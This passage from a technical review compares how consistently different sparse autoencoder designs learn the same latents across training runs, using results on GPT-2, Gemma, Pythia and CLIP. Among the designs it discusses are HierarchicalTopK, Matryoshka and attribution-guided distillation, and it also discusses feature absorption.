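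These experiments suggest that ordering can make the most important latents more consistent across runs, but the rest somewhat less so. Early latents are probably more general, since they have to reconstruct activations with few other latents, so the results are compatible with runs agreeing more on parent concepts. But the agreement score doesn't distinguish early latents that represent parents from those that represent common but specific concepts, such as "comma". Wang and colleagues did not include ordinary TopK SAEs in these language-model comparisons, so we can't tell whether ordered SAEs agree more than those do.

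### Nesting the number of active latents

The largest improvement in agreement comes from HierarchicalTopK SAEs, which Gerasimov and colleagues compared with ordinary TopK SAEs on GPT-2. These SAEs use a single dictionary and a different kind of nesting. They are trained to reconstruct each token's activation well from several numbers of its strongest latents, such as the top 16, 32 and 64, so the nested sets change with the input instead of being fixed parts of the dictionary.

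| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

Latents count as unstable if they reappear in at most 5% of other runs, and as stable if they reappear in at least 95%. With 64 active latents, HierarchicalTopK reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. Poorer reconstruction doesn't seem to fully explain the reduction in unstable latents, because TopK SAEs with 32 and 48 active latents, whose explained variance is just below and just above 0.876, both have more unstable latents than HierarchicalTopK.

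This kind of nesting may have the opposite effect on absorption. Suppose training measures how well a comma is reconstructed from one active latent and from two. If a run has separate latents for $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, the stronger one alone leaves an error of 1. A comma latent with the direction $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ leaves no error with either one or two active latents. If there are enough latents for all the common children, the objective would therefore encourage every run to absorb or split in the same way. The higher agreement could come partly from consistent absorption, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not measure absorption in these SAEs.

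### Hierarchies in image models

Evidence from image models suggests the opposite. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE on activations from three image models. These included Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries, like those of Bussmann and colleagues, and a type that nests the number of active latents. The researchers treated one latent as the parent of another if it usually fired when the other did, then connected these pairs into a hierarchy.

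The SAEs that nested the number of active latents had deeper hierarchies than the SAEs with nested dictionaries, and their general latents fired together with more specific ones more often. This doesn't fit the prediction that nesting the number of active latents encourages absorption. One possible reason is that these SAEs had too few latents to give each specific concept its own complete direction, so they had to combine general and specific latents. The comparison uses a different design and different data from the GPT-2 experiment, so it doesn't show what the HierarchicalTopK SAEs did.

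Grandien and colleagues trained each type of SAE with three random seeds. The table gives the means and standard deviations for SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

| SAE type | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 ± 42 | 225 ± 16 | 80 ± 15 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 ± 99 | 99 ± 2 | 2 ± 1 |
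| Nested number of active latents | 3,341 ± 19 | 1,372 ± 14 | 1,147 ± 29 |
| Explicit hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 ± 0 | 361 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |

These small differences are in the number of latents, and the table doesn't compare what the latents represent. They are therefore too little evidence for Grandien and colleagues' conclusion that the learned structures are not sensitive to training. Three runs could each have about 99 parents but for different concepts, or have the same parents with different children. The counts also give no evidence that nested dictionaries are especially consistent, since the number of latents in their hierarchies varied by about 10% between seeds, compared with 2% for ordinary TopK SAEs.

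The H-SAE figures are even less informative about agreement between runs. An H-SAE combines a general SAE with smaller SAEs for more specific latents, and here each of its 361 parents had exactly 16 children. This structure is the same for every seed by design, regardless of what the latents represent. By Grandien and colleagues' measure, the children were usually not more specific than their parents, so building a hierarchy into the SAE did not produce a meaningful one.

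### Absorption that nesting leaves behind

Grandien and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce complete absorption but remain prone to a softer form, in which the parent latent still fires, but more weakly when its child latent fires strongly. This resembles the partial absorption that the L1 calculation predicts, although the calculation doesn't establish the cause in these SAEs. If the amount of weakening varied between seeds, runs could assign different strengths to a parent concept even if they detected it on the same inputs. Grandien and colleagues did not compare the weakening of individual latents across seeds.

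The measure may also count some sensible behaviour as absorption. In one of their examples, the model might be more confident that an image shows an egg than that the egg is a chicken's, so a strong egg latent alongside a weak chicken latent would be reasonable. They therefore interpret the measure as an average over many images, not as a requirement for each one.

Another objection is that researchers choose the dictionary sizes by hand, so the sizes may not match the levels of a hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues' smallest dictionary for Gemma had 2,048 latents. "Punctuation mark" probably belongs there, but "beetle" may first appear in a larger dictionary, along with the names of individual beetles. Nesting would then not protect the general "beetle" latent from the more specific ones.

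The nested dictionaries have the same sizes in every run, but a concept near a boundary between them could fall on different sides of it in different runs. If "beetle" is in the smallest dictionary in one run, nesting discourages its children in the next group from absorbing it. In another run, "beetle" might narrowly miss the smallest dictionary and share a group with its children, which could then absorb it without worsening any smaller dictionary's reconstruction. This is only a possible mechanism, and no published comparison of Matryoshka runs seems to have tested it.

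Drawing the group sizes at random for each batch avoids fixed boundaries, and an ordered SAE has no groups. However, Bussmann and colleagues found that fixed sizes gave slightly better results on their language-model measures. On Pythia-70M, runs with fixed sizes also agreed more than runs of an ordered SAE, so removing the boundaries doesn't necessarily make runs more alike.

### Carrying latents from one run to the next

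Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that latents within the same prefix can still be redundant or combine several concepts, and that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents recur across runs. To address this, they carry a set of latents, called the core, from one training run to the next.

They began with a public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B and estimated how much each latent in its smallest dictionary affected the model's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect, called the core, and trained a new SAE that included it in every nested reconstruction. They repeated the process for seven cycles, each time selecting a new core from the old core and the smallest group of new latents. The final core contains the 197 latents, out of about 65,000, that they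 selected in both of the last two cycles.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because the runs were not independent. Martin-Linares and Ling copied the encoder weights of the core latents into the next run and froze them, so those latents were certain to be available again. The decoder directions, the biases and all other latents started afresh. The repeated selection of the core latents shows that they remained useful when the rest of the SAE changed, but not that a run from a new seed would discover them. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure, including the first SAE, from different seeds and compare the resulting cores.

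Sharing encoder weights could still be a practical way to make later runs more consistent, but it would also carry over the first run's granularity. For example, if the first run's punctuation latent had encoder weights that suppressed it on commas, later runs would tend to have the same exception.
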